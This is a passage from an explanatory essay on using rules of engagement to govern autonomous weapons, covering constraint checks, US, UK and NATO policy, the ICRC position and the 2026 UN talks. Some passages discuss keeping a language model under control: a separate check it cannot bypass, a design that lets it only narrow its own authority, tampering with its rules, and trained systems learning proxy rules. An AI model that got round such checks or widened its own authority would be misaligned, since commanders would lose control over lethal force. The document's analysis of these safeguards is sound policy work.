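A separate check can only test the data that sensors and people give it, so at Kunduz it would have accepted the informant's claim that no civilians were present. It also has to sit between the model and the weapon, with no way around it. If the model can send commands directly to the gun or change the file of constraints, the check cannot reliably enforce those constraints.

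The three options work best together. Headquarters could check the plan for contradictions and missing capabilities before launch, and a separate module could enforce the measurable limits during the mission. The language model could help with the terms that need judgement, as long as it can only make the machine more cautious. Blycha and colleagues propose this kind of limit for any component that learns from an officer's past decisions. The component may narrow the machine's authority or request another approval, but it may not widen that authority or overrule the fixed rules.

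In Colón, a model under this limit could have flagged the order to shoot all armed civilians when it detected a shopkeeper guarding his door. If it had misclassified him as a threat, it still couldn't have authorised the shot.

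## What do governments, lawyers and the Red Cross say about using ROE to govern autonomous weapons?

"ROE for autonomous weapons" can mean rules on when, where and against what commanders and operators may switch on such a weapon, or rules that the weapon's own software checks each action against. A navy could adopt either without the other. For example, it could order a captain to use an automatic gun for no more than ten minutes at a time without programming that limit into the gun. US policy mostly addresses the people using the weapon, while the main objections from the Red Cross and philosophers concern what the machine would decide.

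### Rules for the people who use the weapon

In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues for regulating people. He notes that international law gives no specific guidance on military AI, and that somebody still has to turn the principles governments have adopted into instructions. ROE already do this for other weapons, and Vestner thinks they could also cover ethical considerations, such as how much error a government will accept.

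ROE are also specific to a mission. A weapon that picks its own targets needs different limits from software that manages medical care, and the same drone may need different limits over a desert and over a town. Commanders with the right authority can change the limits as events develop.

According to Vestner, such ROE could set where operators may use an AI system, or list the tasks they may give it. The rules could require direct, shared or supervisory control, and add time checks. They could also state which unexpected events the system must flag, when the operator must tell a superior, and when a commander must ask a lawyer.

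He adds that ROE could specify when an algorithm that has developed new features needs a new legal review. Such a rule seems a poor fit for a mission profile, because a commander at sea can stop using a weapon that starts to behave differently but lacks the engineers and test range to examine it. ROE could require the commander to switch the weapon off and leave the review to the people who approved it.

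### Two sample measures

The Sanremo Handbook has no series on autonomous weapons, but 33 is a spare number in its group on targeting. A drafter could use it for two measures like these, which are inventions in the Handbook's style and come from neither Sanremo nor NATO:

- **33 B:** Use of (SPECIFY weapon) in autonomous mode is permitted within (SPECIFY area) for (SPECIFY period) after activation.
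- **33 C:** Use of autonomous mode against (SPECIFY types of target) is prohibited.

Number 33 A stays free for an outright ban. In "autonomous mode", the weapon selects and engages its own targets.

Suppose a frigate is protecting a troopship at anchor against missiles and drones from Norland. In 33 B, staff enter the frigate's close-in gun, a circle of 2 nautical miles around the anchorage, and 30 minutes. In 33 C, they list people, vessels and crewed aircraft. The profile also contains Sanremo measures 20 C and 30 A, because the new measures regulate how the ship attacks but do not authorise attacks.

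| Situation | Result under the draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A missile crosses the circle ten minutes after activation | The gun may fire | None |
| A drone enters at minute 29 and is still flying at minute 31 | Unclear whether the gun may finish the engagement | Make the gun stop at minute 30 unless the operator renews the mode |
| The gun is inside the circle and the drone is just outside it | Unclear, since "within" could describe either | Require both to be inside |
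| The operator reactivates the gun every 30 minutes all night | Allowed | Set a total limit and require a fresh look at the traffic each time |
| A company's uncrewed survey aircraft crosses the circle | 33 C does not exclude it | Add a slot for permitted targets to 33 B |

The worst fault is that a list of exclusions doesn't cover anything its drafter forgot, such as the survey aircraft, which the law still protects. If 33 B also contained the words "against (SPECIFY types of target)", and staff wrote "anti-ship missiles", the gun would be barred from firing at the survey aircraft. It would also be barred from firing at Norland's drones until somebody found a description that covered them but not the survey aircraft.

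To apply the exclusion of crewed aircraft, the captain has to know the local air traffic and keep the gun out of autonomous mode whenever a helicopter might enter the circle, while the program needs a sensor good enough to recognise a helicopter when it arrives. A government that wants both protections should write both into the measure.

If a profile includes nothing from Series 33, it will be unclear whether 20 C and 30 A already cover autonomous mode. The series should therefore be compulsory for any force that carries weapons with that mode.

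### American, British and NATO policy

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires every such weapon to leave its commander and operator room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve each target, and what counts as appropriate is open to argument.

The directive makes people responsible for following ROE, and the armed services must certify that operators are trained in the ROE that apply or probably will. The weapon itself only has to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and to stop or request more operator input if it can't. A weapon built to this standard would already enforce the limits in 33 B, including the one at minute 30.

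In the United States, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend crewed ships, bases or crewless vessels against objects such as incoming missiles. Exemption from this review does not give the commander of a crewless vessel permission to fire, which must still come from the ROE.

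President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. No update seems to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can read.

The memorandum is also meant to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a manufacturer built its own ban on certain attacks into a weapon and could tighten the ban remotely, the government would probably object, even if it agreed with the ban, because it wants such limits to come through the chain of command, as ROE do.

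American thinking about targeting is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

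A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Even if this accurately describes current practice, the directive would allow more autonomy.

In 2018 the United Kingdom told the UN weapons talks that it controls its weapons at many points in their life, including through ROE set by people. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement may mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. A captain who filled in 33 B and then let the gun operate unsupervised might meet the policy by having set limits in advance.

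NATO's principles on the responsible use of AI in defence cover matters such as lawfulness and accountability, but they contain no measure that a commander could request. Vestner's Lieber Institute article names MC 362/1 as a possible template for ROE on AI but cites no NATO measure on the subject. Outsiders can't tell whether the newer edition, MC 0362/2, contains one.

If NATO adopted a measure like 33 B, its members would probably apply it differently. One country could attach a caveat that forbids autonomous mode altogether. Two frigates protecting the same anchorage could then carry the same gun and face the same threat, but only one would be allowed to leave the gun in autonomous mode. The force commander would have to know this before deciding which ship to put on the side facing Norland.

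### The case for letting the machine apply the rules

Supporters of machines that apply rules themselves usually argue first that machines are consistent. As Schieman recounts, Arkin argued in a 2009 book that robots need only do better than soldiers, whose record is poor. He cited a US Army survey of troops back from Iraq that found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A machine applies the same limit on the last day of a tour as on the first, but it also repeats its mistakes. If an engineer enters a minimum distance of 50 metres instead of 500, every vessel in the fleet will pass too close to trawlers.

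Software can also record which measure allowed or blocked each action, along with the sensor data it used. An investigator could check this record against other evidence without relying on a frightened gunner's memory. The US directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. But a log records only what the program received, which may include false reports.

Speed matters most against missiles, which may leave no time for a person to consult a profile. The need for speed supports fast refusals as much as fast attacks. A check that stops the gun from firing at a helicopter adds almost no delay and takes no decision away from the captain. The dispute is about software that also decides when an attack may go ahead.

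### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) opposes letting machines decide whether an attack is lawful. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026 with a summary and editorial updates, it argues that the law of armed conflict places its duties on human beings. Commanders and combatants must make this legal judgment themselves and remain accountable for it. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack comply with the law.

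According to the paper, someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that began when somebody activated the weapon. At that moment the user has to assess every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period in which the weapon operates.

For the frigate's gun, the captain has to consider what might fly through a circle of 2 nautical miles in half an hour, which is manageable with a radar picture and a list of scheduled flights. A drone that searches a valley for two days could meet an ambulance, a surrendering platoon or a school bus, and no commander could assess all of that beforehand. The period in a measure such as 33 B should therefore be no longer than the commander can reliably forecast.

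This position allows software that can only block attacks. A constraint set that blocks a shot because the target is outside the circle does not determine whether any other shot is lawful. The captain made that judgement when activating the gun. The ICRC's objection applies when the software returns "permitted" for an attack that no person has assessed. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes systems whose only autonomy is in functions such as navigation, so the objection doesn't cover a program that keeps a vessel 500 metres from trawlers.

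Lawyers who share Jensen's reading of Article 57 would deny that a human must do the analysis. They would still need a way to hold a person responsible if the analysis is wrong, and the ICRC's approach provides one by tying the decision to the weapon's activation.

The ICRC wants some weapons banned whatever an ROE profile contains, including those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It thinks a weapon would probably be unlawful if machine learning changed how it behaves during an attack. Vestner, by contrast, suggests that adjustable ROE could guide systems that learn from new inputs. The ICRC has the stronger argument about weapons that learn while active, because ROE cannot permit what the law forbids, and a limit on area does not restrict what a changed program will attack inside it. Vestner's suggestion makes more sense for systems that receive updates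 between missions, when engineers can test them again.

The other group is weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier may surrender or fall wounded seconds before a strike, and the ICRC thinks a stored target profile can hardly account for everything people do in war. It sees a similar problem with objects that become lawful targets only because of how they are used, such as a house with a sniper in it. Warships and military radars are easier cases because they are military objectives by nature.

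For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the type of target and on the duration, scale and area of use. It would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only with effective supervision and a way to switch them off in time. Most of these requirements could be written into the slots of 33 B and 33 C. Many armed forces already work under such limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene.

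But a government that puts a limit in its ROE can remove it the following week, in secret and for good military reasons. The ICRC sees a trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use these weapons and what they may target. This helps explain why it wants a treaty.

### Following a rule and merely complying with it

Schieman doubts that matching behaviour is enough. He uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, in which people follow a rule only if they accept it and their acceptance explains what they do. While typing his essay, he says, he complies with countless rules that he isn't following, including an imaginary one that requires wearing shoes at the computer. Likewise, a weapon might comply with the ban on attacking civilians throughout a test because it had learned to spare people who stand still, and then attack a civilian who runs.

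Schieman has some sympathy with the objection that only results matter, and accepts that machines which merely complied might still leave everyone better off than human soldiers do. But he worries about situations unlike the training examples. A system trained on lawful conduct would, at best, learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, and nobody could be sure how the two differed. His essay appeared in early 2024, and his remarks about trained systems coping badly with new tasks may be less true of newer models, though it remains uncertain which rule a model has learned.

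A constraint set answers part of this objection because it contains the rule itself. If measure 53 A stops a vessel from closing on a trawler, an engineer can point to the line that stopped it, so the rule explains the behaviour even if the software cannot "accept" it as a person does. But the label "fishing vessel" usually comes from a trained image recogniser, and Schieman's doubt applies to the recogniser. Engineers would have to test it on boats that were not in its training data, in fog, at night and with nets piled over the wheelhouse.

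He also argues that people rarely apply one rule at a time. They have to decide which rule takes precedence, what earlier cases suggest, and what each rule is for. In his example, the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects vehicles marked with the red cross. ROE in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, including some that seemed to be giving life-saving medical care, because fighters also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.

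Suppose an unmarked pickup truck stops beside two wounded insurgents. A program that checks for the emblem finds none, and the profile permits an attack on the vehicle. A soldier who sees the driver bandaging a man's leg may hold fire, knowing that the emblem exists to protect the wounded. The priority rules in a constraint set can determine which of two measures takes precedence, but they do not contain the reason for either. A drafter who thought of this case could require the software to refer the decision to a person whenever a vehicle stops beside casualties.

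### What an enemy could learn from the software

Unlike a pocket card, which contains little that would help an enemy, a constraint set contains the distances, areas and conditions of a classified profile in a form any engineer can read. If a crewless vessel runs aground on a hostile coast, the enemy may learn how close a boat can come before the vessel reacts, and which allies have forbidden their ships to fire. The US directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the consequences of interference. Encryption helps while the vessel is switched off, but the software must decrypt the rules to apply them, so the key must be on board or accessible from the vessel while it operates.

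The enemy may not need to obtain the vessel to learn its limit. A trawler with a rangefinder can approach slowly and record the distance at which the vessel turns away. If the vessel turns at 550 metres every time, two or three approaches will reveal the limit. Human captains are harder to predict because they differ from one another and change their minds.

Designers could make the vessel choose its turning distance at random, say between 550 and 900 metres, so that a single approach would reveal little. After 50 approaches, however, the closest turn would on average be within 7 metres of the true minimum. Randomness would only delay the enemy, so headquarters would have to change the limits before the enemy had collected enough observations.

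Staff can also limit what an enemy could steal by loading a patrol vessel with only the measures for its own task and area, and giving them an early expiry date. Retained measures can stay at headquarters until a commander releases them. The policy limits are secret, but the legal limits need less protection because the treaties are public and an enemy already knows that the vessel may not attack a hospital.

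An attacker who can change the rules is more dangerous than one who can only read them. The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing and deception make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. Someone who altered the circle in 33 B, or gave the gun a false position, could move the permitted area over a shipping lane while the log still recorded full compliance. The vessel should reject any profile without a valid digital signature from headquarters, and compare its satellite position with its radar and charts.

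If the ROE bind only the captain, the gun does not need to store most of the profile. It needs its area, time limit and target types, but not the other allies' caveats or the conditions for releasing a retained measure.

### The UN talks

The ICRC had hoped that governments would use the 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties and covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference, held in Geneva, ended in the early hours of 21 November.

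Governments agreed to spend two more years on the regulation of autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

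The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that almost all the others support. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. An Associated Press report, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, says that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

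Countries that joined a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people could not authorize those weapons in their ROE. Until such a ban exists, governments that don't accept the ICRC's reading of existing law can decide in their own ROE profiles whether to permit them. NATO members would have to decide jointly. Belgium and the United States took opposite sides in Geneva, and either could use its seat on the North Atlantic Council to block a measure that permitted autonomous mode.
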